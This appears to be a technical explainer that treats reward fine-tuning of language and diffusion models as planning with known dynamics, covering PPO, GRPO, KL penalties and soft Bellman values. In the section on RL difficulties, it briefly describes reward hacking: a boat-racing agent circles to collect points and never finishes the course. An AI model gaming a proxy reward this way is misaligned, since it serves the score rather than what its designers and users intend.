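# Reward fine-tuning of generative models as planning with known dynamics

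## Text and image generation as a sequence of decisions

Reward fine-tuning is a late stage in training generative models, which write text or produce images. Developers start with a pretrained model, also called a base model, that has learned to imitate a large body of data. They then adjust it so that its outputs score higher on a numerical measure of quality, called the reward. The methods come from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning that studies how to learn to act well from rewards. RL developed around games and robot control, where each choice changes the situation for the next.

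Generating text or an image is also a sequence of decisions, because models do it in steps. The program that runs the model determines what follows from each step, and anyone who has the program can compute it. A robot's designers, by contrast, often cannot predict what follows from its movements, because that depends on physics.

### States, actions and rewards

RL researchers formulate such problems as Markov decision processes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the parts with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the current situation, here the room's temperature, such as 65°F. The *action* is what the system chooses to do, here turning the heater on or off. The *transition rule*, also called the dynamics, gives the next state from the current state and the action. For the thermostat, it describes how fast the room warms with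 the heater on and cools with it off. The *reward* is a number for each step, here 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The *policy*, written π, is the rule for choosing actions, such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise". In general, it assigns a probability to each action in each state.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run, or episode. Suppose the room warms by two degrees per step when the heater is on and cools by two when it is off, and the reward depends on the temperature reached. Starting from 65°F, the policy just described takes the room to 67, 69, 71 and 69, for rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1 and a return of 3. Leaving the heater on takes it to 67, 69, 71 and 73, for rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 0 and a return of 2. RL algorithms search for the policy with the highest expected return.

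The probability of any particular episode is a product of factors from the policy and factors from the transition rule:

p(episode) = p(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Training changes π but not p. In Lambert's example, the thermostat is not given p at the start, and it can gather evidence about how the room behaves only by switching the heater and recording the temperature.

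### Planning and learning from an environment

The rules of chess and Go supply the transition rule directly, as *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) points out, so a program can try a move, examine the resulting position, take the move back and try another before it plays. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, call this reversible access to the dynamics, meaning that the program can compute the result of any action in any state, in any order. A *known model* is a transition rule that the optimiser can compute exactly, without having to learn it by acting in the world, and *planning* is finding good actions by computation on such a model.

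When a robot walks on ground it has never crossed, nobody can look up how far its foot will slide on wet leaves. The robot has to take the step to find out, and *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020) stresses that it cannot undo the step, even if it falls. This is *learning from an environment*, which means finding good actions when the transition rule can be discovered only by acting.

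A middle course is to estimate the transition rule from recorded experience and then plan with the estimate. In the simplest version described by Moerland and colleagues, the estimated probability of reaching state s′ from s by action a is the number of times a led from s to s′, divided by the number of times a was taken in s. The table of counts grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state, so engineers usually fit a neural network instead. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), an accurate model is often hard to obtain this way when the system has many dimensions, responds nonlinearly or behaves randomly. A planner that searches hard enough may then settle on actions that look good only because the estimated model is wrong, a failure known as *model exploitation*.

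Dynamics are known if a program can compute the probability of each possible next state, even when chance is involved. Backgammon has known dynamics because a program can compute the odds of every dice roll. Lambert's second example, a cart that must keep a pole upright, follows deterministic equations of motion, but a learner without those equations has to push the cart to find out what happens.

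### Language models

A language model generates text one token at a time. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3). At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. The program running the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it reaches a length limit or draws a special token that ends the response.

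Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, set out the standard way to describe text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt x together with the tokens y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ produced so far, and the action is the next token yₜ. The policy is the language model itself. The transition rule is concatenation, which adds yₜ to the end of the text, so the next state is known without experiment. For example, if the state is "The capital of France is" and the action is "Paris", the next state is "The capital of France is Paris". *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this correspondence exact.

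All the randomness now sits in the policy. Each transition factor in the episode formula equals 1, and the probability of a whole response becomes the product of its token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The reward is usually a single score for the finished response, with zero reward at every earlier step. Many RL problems discount later rewards by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all training code for language models sets γ to 1, so the return from every token is the final score. A smaller γ would make a correct long answer worth less than a correct short one.

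A second description treats the whole response as one action, chosen from a vast number of possible responses with the prompt as context. There are no transitions, and RL researchers call this a contextual bandit. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, see its main appeal as removing the need to explore the dynamics, "since they are deterministic". The cart and pole example suggests that the learner can skip this exploration because the dynamics are known, rather than because they are deterministic. The two descriptions concern the same process, and the product formula converts one into the other. In practice they are mixed. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, remark that the usual pipeline learns its reward for complete responses, as in a bandit, but optimises token by token. The token-level description includes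 partial responses, which is useful for any method that evaluates or restarts from one.

All this holds while the model writes a single uninterrupted response. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that the transitions stop being deterministic once a user's reply or a tool's output enters the text between turns.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to remove noise. During training, a program mixes random noise into real images at many strengths, up to the point where nothing of the picture remains, and a neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image. Generation starts with pure noise, x_T. In each round of *denoising*, the network estimates the noise in the image, and the program removes part of it and usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. The result is the input to the next round, and after T rounds it is the clean image x₀. In a text-to-image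 model, the network also receives the prompt. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, write each round as a draw from a normal distribution. The network computes the mean from xₜ, the noise schedule fixes the variance, and the draw is xₜ₋₁.

In their decision process, the state is the noisy image xₜ and the action is the next, less noisy image xₜ₋₁. The next state is the action itself, so the transition rule is the identity map. The policy is the denoising step, and the reward comes only at the end, as a score for x₀. Uehara and colleagues note in one line that the transition dynamics are known here, unlike in standard RL. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) gives a closely related version in which the state also includes the prompt and the step number, and the transition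 rule also lowers the step number by one.

The transition rule is known whether the action is defined as an entire image or as the network's mean. The first definition makes the rule trivial, which may seem like a trick. Under the second, the fresh noise is part of the transition, so the rule would be random, like the dice in backgammon, but still known because the program sets the size of the noise.

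Splitting generation into steps also lets an RL algorithm use exact probabilities. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black et al., 2023) compares its method with an earlier one that considered only finished images and had to approximate the probability of each. A single denoising step is a normal distribution, so its probability has an exact formula. Some newer image generators use flow matching, which follows a deterministic path from the starting noise to the image and so leaves an RL algorithm no step probabilities to raise or lower. Flow-GRPO, a method for fine-tuning such models, therefore adds noise along the path, in an amount that in theory leaves the distribution of images at every stage unchanged. The released models examined in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) generated images in 10 steps during training and 40 during evaluation.

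### The reward and the KL penalty

Rewards come from several places. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to give the preferred one a higher score. The usual recipe assumes that a rater prefers output A to output B with probability

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

so a lead of one point corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that made this recipe standard, used some 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the RL stage, by Lambert's account.

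For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace the raters by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the code against tests. Images can be checked automatically too. The GenEval reward in the Flow-GRPO models gives partial credit for the correct number of each object, colours and spatial relations. Other developers ask a language model to grade the output, and biologists fine-tune diffusion models on predicted properties of molecules, such as the stability of a protein. Each of these scores is a *proxy reward*, the reward that training optimises, as distinct from what the designers want.

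Maximising the proxy alone can pull a model far from the fluent text or realistic images it started with. The standard objective therefore subtracts a charge for moving away from the base model:

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) over outputs y drawn from the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning raises the probability of an answer from 1% to 50%, the log-ratio for that answer is log 50, or about 3.9. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, this reduces the answer's reward by 0.39 points. Because probabilities multiply across steps, their logs add, so the penalty is a sum with one term for each token or denoising step. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from the base model to increase its reward. The best possible policy under this objective is the base model's distribution reweighted by exp(reward/β).

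In practice, the "base model" in the penalty has often had some supervised training on example answers before the RL stage begins. Lambert reports that many teams training on automatically checked problems no longer use the penalty.

### PPO and GRPO

Most reward fine-tuning of language models uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples a batch of outputs from the current model, scores them, and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected while lowering the rest. An additional network, the value network, provides the expectation by predicting the eventual return from each partial output. The difference between the outcome and this prediction is called the *advantage*. To limit how much one batch changes the model, PPO also removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, often written ε, beyond its old value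 in the direction the advantage favours.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops the value network. It generates several outputs for the same prompt and calculates each output's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token of an answer usually receives that answer's advantage. The Flow-GRPO models apply the same method to groups of 24 images.

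Both algorithms need only sampled outputs, their rewards and the policy's log-probabilities, an approach known as a *score-function gradient*. Neither uses the transition rule, even though it is known, and both would run in much the same way if the effects of each token were unpredictable. Yang and colleagues classify nearly all RL fine-tuning of language models as model-free in this sense.

RL has three long-standing difficulties. *Exploration* is the search for good actions that the current policy rarely or never takes. *Credit assignment* is working out how much each of many actions contributed to a final reward. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward while the intended objective gets worse. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for collecting items, so it circled one small area to gather them and never finished the course. RL researchers developed much of their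 understanding of all three difficulties on problems where the learner also had to discover how the world responds to its actions. When the transition rule is known from the start, some parts of each difficulty may disappear while others remain.

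## What is known in reward fine-tuning, and whether fine-tuning counts as planning

The phrase "known model" covers several properties, and different techniques depend on different ones. A chess program and a language model both work with a known transition rule, but some techniques that suit one are useless for the other.

### Six properties of a known model

A transition rule is *deterministic* if the same action in the same state always has the same result. A known rule can still be random, as in backgammon, where the dice affect each turn. A deterministic rule can also be unknown, as with a combination lock when you don't have the combination.

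A *reset* returns the process to a chosen intermediate state, so a program can continue differently from there. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, treat this ability as the defining feature of a model. RL algorithms usually assume only that they can return to a starting state, and otherwise they must continue from wherever the last action took them.

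A transition rule is *differentiable* if a program can compute how a tiny change in the action would change the next state. A planner can then use calculus to work backwards from the reward to the actions that would raise it. The compute needed to run the rule also matters, because planners try many actions. A planner must also evaluate each result, so it helps if the optimiser can obtain the reward of any output on demand. Strictly, the reward is separate from the transition rule, but discussions of known models often assume it is available.

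| | Token generation | Denoising | Chess | Physics simulator | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition rule known | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the simulated world | No |
| Deterministic | Yes | Yes, if the action is the next image | Yes | Usually | No |
| Reset to any state | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Differentiable | No | Yes | No | In some simulators | No |
| Cheap to run | Yes, but choosing a token takes a pass through the network | Yes, but choosing the next image takes a pass through the network | Yes | Varies widely | No |
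| Reward available at will | From a program, yes; from people, no | From a program, yes; from people or a laboratory, no | Yes, once the game is over | Yes, if a program computes it | Only by acting |

Token generation is not differentiable because tokens are discrete, so a token such as "Paris" can't be changed by a small amount, while the numbers that make up a noisy image can. A robot simulator's rule is known because it is written as a program, but it only approximates the physical world, so a policy that works in simulation may fail on a real robot. Text generation has no such gap because appending a token is the same operation in training and in use.

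The robot lacks all six properties. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture in Stanford University's CS 224R course (2025), describes a five-fingered robot hand that learned to rotate a pair of balls in about four hours. A second robot arm had to put the ball back before each new attempt, and the hardware was too fragile for an algorithm that needed many attempts.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the states in text generation form a tree, meaning that only one sequence of tokens leads to a given partial response. In chess, by contrast, several orders of moves can lead to the same position, so a program can store its evaluation of a position and look it up when another line of play arrives there. For a language model, experience with one partial response helps with another only if the network generalises.

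### The argument that fine-tuning is planning

The case for treating reward fine-tuning as planning has three steps:

1. The transition rule is known.
2. The optimiser can evaluate the reward of any output.
3. Therefore no fact about an environment remains to be learned, and what is left is computation.

Similarly, the grid and rules of a Sudoku puzzle determine its solution. Finding that solution can still take a long time, even though the solver learns nothing new about the world.

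Swamy and colleagues give an argument of this sort for RLHF. Once developers have trained a reward model on human comparisons and fixed it, the text that the language model generates contains no further information about what the raters prefer. They also prove that optimising the reward model by RL yields the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons, under idealised assumptions that include policies and reward models being able to represent the same set of reward functions. In practice RL usually gives better results than direct fitting, and Swamy and colleagues favour a computational explanation. For many tasks, recognising a good answer is simpler than producing one, so the reward model is easier to learn than the policy. RL then has far fewer policies to search through, because it only needs to find one that is optimal for this simple reward. If they are right, the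 RL stage is planning for a reward that an earlier stage has learned.

The transitions are known while the model writes a single uninterrupted response, but not once tools or users reply. Whether the rewards are known is more doubtful. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes text generation as a decision process with known transitions and a missing reward, which developers have to infer from data. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count an algorithm's reward queries separately from the outputs it samples from the model. Rewards are often scarcer than samples because people have to read the responses or a slow program has to check a proof.

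Uehara and colleagues make a similar distinction for diffusion models. When an accurate reward function is available, the main concern is the amount of computation. When the reward function is unknown, developers also have to limit how much feedback they use and avoid outputs unlike anything in their data, for which a learned reward may be far too high.

The premise is therefore true of a proxy reward that a program computes, but not of the human judgement that the proxy often stands for. A reward model can score any response quickly, but its score does not establish whether people would prefer that response. Developers who optimise against a fixed reward model are planning with respect to that model, including its mistakes. If they collect new human comparisons during training, they are also learning from the world, but about the reward rather than the transitions.

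Even a perfect reward would leave a gap in the third step, because developers train on a sample of prompts and want good responses to other prompts too. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, isolated this problem by training small language models on a single mathematics problem. In each round, the model wrote one response and received a reward of 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. In one experiment, a Llama model with a billion parameters went from solving its training problem about 10% of the time to 100% in some 200 rounds, at which point the planning problem was solved. Over the same rounds, its accuracy on a large set of other problems rose from about 2% to 40%.

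An OLMo model of similar size also learned its training problem but did not improve on the others. The transition rule and the type of reward were the same, so the difference must come from the networks and what they had learned before. Part of the Llama model's gain may come from learning to present answers in a form the checker accepts, since its starting accuracy was only 2%.

Training must therefore still infer from samples what people will ask and what they will want in reply. Knowing which state follows each token doesn't provide this information. If developers fix the reward and the set of prompts, the argument that fine-tuning counts as planning succeeds, and the remaining problem is computational.

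### How the transition rule drops out of the policy gradient

The standard algorithms do not treat the problem this way, and their basic formula shows why. Let τ stand for an episode, R(τ) for its total reward and θ for the adjustable weights of the policy network. The expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(τ) · R(τ),

where the sum runs over all possible episodes and p_θ(τ) is the product of policy and transition factors given earlier. Training needs the gradient ∇J, the direction in which a small change in θ increases J fastest. Since R(τ) does not depend on θ,

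∇J = Σ ∇p_θ(τ) · R(τ).

No program can list all the episodes, but it can estimate an average by sampling. The derivative of log p is ∇p / p, so ∇p equals p · ∇log p, and the sum becomes an average over episodes drawn from the current policy:

∇J = E[ R(τ) · ∇log p_θ(τ) ].

The logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum:

log p_θ(τ) = log p(s₀) + Σ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

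Only the policy terms contain θ. The starting state and the transitions do not depend on the network's weights, so their gradients are zero and they disappear:

∇J = E[ R(τ) · Σ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ].

This is the score-function gradient. The REINFORCE algorithm follows it directly by sampling episodes and raising the log-probability of each action in proportion to the episode's reward. The transition probabilities cancel out of the gradient, which is useful for a robot because they are unknown. In text generation, every transition has probability 1, so its logarithm is zero and there is no unknown term to cancel.

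Practical versions subtract a baseline B from the reward to reduce noise. The probabilities of all episodes add up to 1 for any θ, so the average of ∇log p_θ(τ) is zero and a constant baseline does not change the expected gradient. Suppose a model with a single weight θ chooses the right answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)), currently 25%, and a wrong answer otherwise. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for the wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the right answer contributes 0.75 and the wrong one 0, for an average of 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, they contribute 0.5625 and 0.0625, which gives the same average with less than half the variance.

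*One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) shows that several algorithms for language models differ mainly in this baseline. GRPO uses the group's average reward, while RLOO leaves the response being scored out of the average. ReMax uses the reward of the response the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. PPO's formula is more complicated, but it also contains no transition terms.

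These algorithms use the transition rule to generate their samples, since a program has to append the tokens. GRPO also starts every response in a group from the same prompt, which is a reset to a starting state. In their standard forms, none of these algorithms returns to the middle of a response to try another continuation, and none differentiates through the steps of generation.

### The whole response as one action

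If the algorithms make so little use of the individual steps, a description of the problem may not need them either. Cai argues for describing it as a contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context and the complete response is one action. He stresses that prompts come independently from a fixed dataset, so no response affects which prompt comes next. Machine translation researchers took the contextual-bandit view before large language models existed. Their systems produced a whole translation and received one score for it. *Back to Basics* (2024) likewise reduces the decision process to two states, the prompt and the finished response, and argues that RLHF doesn't need to model partial responses.

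This reduction requires deterministic transitions. Choosing a sequence of tokens determines the text, but a backgammon player cannot choose a whole sequence of moves in advance because the best move depends on the next roll of the dice. Foster and colleagues remark in a footnote that known, deterministic transitions make the problem statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit. This means that, with unlimited computation, describing the problem token by token would not reduce the number of reward evaluations needed to find a good policy.

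Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, go further and argue that GRPO is hardly RL at all. Their derivation assumes a reward of 1 or 0 and leaves out the KL penalty and the limit on update size. All correct responses to a prompt then have the same positive advantage, and all wrong ones the same negative advantage. The update amounts to supervised learning on the model's own outputs, with correct responses as examples to imitate and wrong ones as examples to avoid. This simpler procedure performed about as well as GRPO on school mathematics problems and the Countdown number puzzle.

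Samineni and colleagues trace the collapse to two assumptions. The first, that the state is the text so far, is true of text generation. The second, that every token deserves equal credit, is a design choice in GRPO. A different algorithm could evaluate partial responses and give some tokens more credit than others. Their experiments show that GRPO uses little of the sequential structure, but leave open whether another algorithm could benefit from it.

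The main reply to the bandit view is computational. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible 100-token responses, and an algorithm that treats them as unrelated actions has practically no chance of finding a rare good one. A Sudoku solver could also treat the completed grid as one action, with a reward of 1 for the right grid. This would be correct, but it would leave out how people usually solve the puzzle, by ruling out partly filled grids.

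*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan et al., 2024) gives an example in which rewarding each token, instead of only the complete response, greatly reduces the number of tries a learner needs. Let A be the vocabulary size and H the response length. The reward is the log-probability that a strong model assigns to the text, and at least one response has probability A^(−ξ) or more, for some number ξ that is usually much smaller than H. A learner that receives only a score for each complete response may have to try all A^H responses. A learner that receives a reward for every token can discard all continuations of a beginning that is already too improbable, so it needs at most A^(ξ+1) tries. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, a response length of 20 and ξ = 3, that is 10,000 tries instead of 10²⁰.

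The example does not refute the claim of statistical equivalence, because the second learner receives extra information, the token rewards. In reply, Foster and colleagues accept the equivalence but prove that an algorithm that explores token by token can run faster under additional assumptions about the form of the value function. Its running time depends on how much probability the base model gives to good individual tokens, rather than to good complete responses. For example, if the base model gives each token of a good 100-token response a probability of one half, the complete response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

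### Planning at decision time and planning stored in the weights

A developer can also use the known rule without training anything. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n responses to a prompt, a program scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Random shooting, a planner used in robotics, has the same design. It draws many sequences of actions at random, computes where each would lead, and picks the best. The Stanford lecture, which also calls it "guess & check", describes it as simple and fast on parallel hardware but poor when there are many actions to choose.

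Selecting from sampled responses can work for language models because the base model already produces good candidates. If each response has a 10% chance of being correct, 20 responses include at least one correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 2% of the time if the chance is 0.1%. Uehara and colleagues describe the same limitation for diffusion models, where selecting from samples works mainly when the base model is already likely to produce outputs with high rewards.

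Tree search uses computation more selectively. It extends several partial responses, estimates how promising each one is, and continues from the best. This requires resets and some way to evaluate unfinished text. With both methods, a program that has found a good response can print it, because the rule is known and the text will come out exactly as planned. A robot planning with a learned model, by contrast, typically carries out the first step of its plan, observes the result and plans again, in case the model was wrong.

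Best-of-n sampling and tree search plan at decision time and discard the results, so they repeat the work for every prompt. Training can instead store the results in the network's weights. The cross-entropy method, an improvement on random shooting that the lecture also describes, samples many action sequences, keeps the best, fits a new sampling distribution to them and repeats. RAFT, a fine-tuning method that Samineni and colleagues review, uses the same loop to train a model. It generates responses, keeps those with high rewards, fine-tunes the model on them and repeats. Unlike the cross-entropy method, which fits its distribution to one situation, RAFT updates a network that answers every prompt.

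AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is the best-known example of training a policy on search results. For each position, its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a tree search uses the rules to explore possible continuations, starting with the moves the network rates as most probable and returning most often to those that turn out well. If the network gives a move a probability of 20% but the search explores it in 60 of 100 trials, the program trains the network to give that move about 60% in that position. It also trains the network to predict the final result of the game. The improved network then guides the next search, which finds even better moves. This method is called *expert iteration*, with the slow search as the expert and the fast network as the apprentice.

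STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) applies a similar pattern to language models. The model writes out its reasoning on a set of problems, a program keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer, and training on these attempts produces the model for the next round. Samineni and colleagues describe GRPO similarly, as a search through the base model's possible solutions followed by training on what the search finds.

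The expert in these methods is much weaker than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero runs a new search from every position in a game, so the network has a separate target for each move. STaR and GRPO test only complete responses, so they reward a mistaken step along with the rest if the response ends correctly. AlphaZero also fits the argument for planning better than language models do. The rules of chess define winning, so its reward is exactly what the designers want, and all its games begin from the same position, so it doesn't have to generalise from a sample of prompts.

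AlphaZero is hard to classify because it plans on a known model and also learns a policy. Moerland and colleagues define planning as using a model and keeping only a temporary solution for the current situation, and RL as storing a lasting solution for all states. They class AlphaZero as model-based RL with a known model. By the same definitions, best-of-n sampling is planning, and GRPO is model-free RL because it stores its solution in the weights and doesn't use the model to look ahead. If planning instead means any computation on a known model, wherever the result is stored, then fine-tuning on fixed prompts with a fixed reward is a planning problem, though most developers solve it with algorithms designed for unknown dynamics.

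## The exact solution when transitions are known

With a fixed reward, the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution. One formula gives the best distribution over complete responses, and another gives the value of any partial response. The second formula depends on transitions being deterministic, as they are in text generation but not in many RL problems.

### The tilted distribution

Fix a prompt, and let π(y) be the probability of a complete response y and r(y) its reward. The objective is the average reward minus the KL penalty:

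J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_base(y) ) ].

The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The terms in the inner brackets do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z = Σ π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β), turns them into a probability distribution, the *tilted distribution*:

π*(y) = π_base(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

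In terms of π*, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Training cannot change β log Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the tilted distribution is the only optimum, and its score is β log Z. The result is old, but new training methods still start from it, including the one in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026).

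Any other policy falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from π*. For this reason, *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends comparing fine-tuning methods by reward minus KL penalty.

Tilting multiplies the odds of one response over another by e for every β by which its reward is higher. A reward difference of one point multiplies the odds by about 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, and a response that the base model never produces still has zero probability.

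In practice, training only approaches this optimum. The network may be unable to represent π* exactly, and PPO and GRPO optimise approximations of the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes. There are far too many possible responses to calculate Z by listing them. A language model also writes one token at a time, so a usable solution must give the probability of each next token.

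### Soft values

The *soft value* V*(s) of a partial response s is the best KL-penalised reward obtainable from that point, counting the penalty only on tokens still to come. For a complete response y, it is r(y).

A program could in principle calculate soft values backwards from the end. Let Q*(s, a) be the best KL-penalised reward obtainable after the model adds token a to s. Choosing a is then the same problem as choosing y above, with tokens in place of responses and Q* in place of the reward. The solution has the same form:

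π*(a | s) = π_base(a | s) · exp( (Q*(s, a) − V*(s)) / β )

V*(s) = β log E[ exp(Q*(s, a)/β) ], with a drawn from π_base.

The equation for V* is a *soft Bellman equation*. The ordinary Bellman equation, the basis of most planning methods in RL, takes the maximum over actions instead. As β approaches zero, the soft version approaches this maximum. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) points out that the maximum is then only over tokens to which the base model gives some probability. As β grows, the soft version approaches the base model's average reward.

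The transition rule enters through Q*. In general an action may lead to several next states, and Q*(s, a) is the average of V* over them. In text generation there is only one next state, s with a appended, so Q*(s, a) = V*(sa). Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation, dividing by β and exponentiating both sides gives

exp(V*(s)/β) = E[ exp(V*(sa)/β) ].

The logarithm has cancelled, and exp(V*/β) is now a plain average of the same quantity one token later. That quantity is in turn an average over the token after it, and so on to the end of the response, where V* equals r(y). An average of averages over tokens drawn from the base model is a single average over the base model's complete continuations:

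V*(s) = β log E[ exp(r(y)/β) ], with y a continuation of s drawn from π_base.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, state this theorem for every decision process with deterministic transitions and credit it to earlier work.

V* is the value of the optimal policy, but the expectation on the right is over the base model, so developers can estimate V* without finding the optimal policy. They sample many completions of s from the base model, score each one, average exp(r/β), take the logarithm and multiply by β.

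RL algorithms usually have no such formula for V*. Many of them use *bootstrapping*, which trains a network's value estimate for each state to match the same network's estimate for the next state. The targets shift whenever the network changes, and Zhou and colleagues describe the technique as notoriously unstable with deep networks. PPO's value network has a related difficulty, because the policy it evaluates changes throughout training. The closed formula provides a fixed target, so estimating V* becomes ordinary supervised learning. Zhou and colleagues use a value function learned this way to guide the base model's choice of tokens without changing its weights. The same scored continuations work for any β, because β enters only after the scoring.

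The estimate can still need many samples. Suppose β is 0.1 and the base model reaches a correct answer, which has reward 1, once in a thousand continuations of s. The soft value is then 0.31, but a batch of 100 continuations contains no correct answer about 90% of the time, and the estimate is 0.

### A worked example

Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A 90% of the time and by method B 10% of the time. Method A leads to the correct answer in 10% of attempts and method B in 60%. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.5, so exp(r/β) is 7.39 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The soft values after the choice of method are

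V*(A) = 0.5 · log(0.1 · 7.39 + 0.9 · 1) = 0.25

V*(B) = 0.5 · log(0.6 · 7.39 + 0.4 · 1) = 0.79.

| | Method A | Method B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the base model | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the base model | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Soft value | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Probability under the optimal policy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the optimal policy | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

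The overall soft value of 0.34 follows from V*(A) and V*(B) by the soft Bellman equation. It also follows directly from the base model's overall accuracy, since 0.5 · log(0.15 · 7.39 + 0.85 · 1) ≈ 0.34.

The optimal policy chooses method B more often, but most of its improvement comes from carrying out both methods better. If it changed only the choice of method, its accuracy would be 22%.

At β = 0.5, the optimal policy's average reward of 0.57 minus its KL penalty of 0.23 equals the soft value of 0.34. A policy that always answered correctly would have a penalty of at least 0.5 · log(1/0.15), or 0.95, and so a net score of at most 0.05. The unchanged base model scores higher than that, with a reward of 0.15 and no penalty. But at β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers correctly more than 99.9% of the time.

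### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret tilting as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

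exp(r/β) can be a probability only if no reward exceeds zero. Subtracting 1 from both rewards in the example ensures this without changing the tilted distribution. A correct answer then has probability exp(0) = 1 and a wrong one exp(−2) ≈ 0.135. If a filter keeps each answer from the base model with this probability, correct answers make up 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.85 · 0.135) ≈ 57% of what it keeps, the same share as under the optimal policy.

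This filter, called rejection sampling, is a working algorithm that needs no training. *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control* (Tang, 2024) notes that it works for any reward with an upper limit and gives the average number of attempts per accepted output. That average is 3.8 in the example and about 960 with β = 0.1 and one correct answer in a thousand.

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to explain the KL penalty. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, so a model asked for a story might always write the same one. They call this distribution collapse and point out that it would occur even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration. They conclude that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning, citing methods that move the model towards a target distribution without maximising a reward and work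 about as well as KL-penalised RL.

The argument is more convincing for stories and conversation than for mathematics. A mathematics problem often has one correct answer, so a narrow distribution does less harm, and many teams training on such problems drop the penalty.

The Bayesian reading also separates the choice of a target from the computation needed to reach it. The base model, the reward and β determine the target, which is the tilted distribution, before training begins. A disappointing result may come from a reward that fails to express what the designers want or from training that fails to approximate the target, and only the latter is a failure of planning.

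The word "posterior" can mislead, however, because a reward is not an observation about the world. Developers choose β, and halving it has the same effect as counting the evidence twice. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance for such choices.

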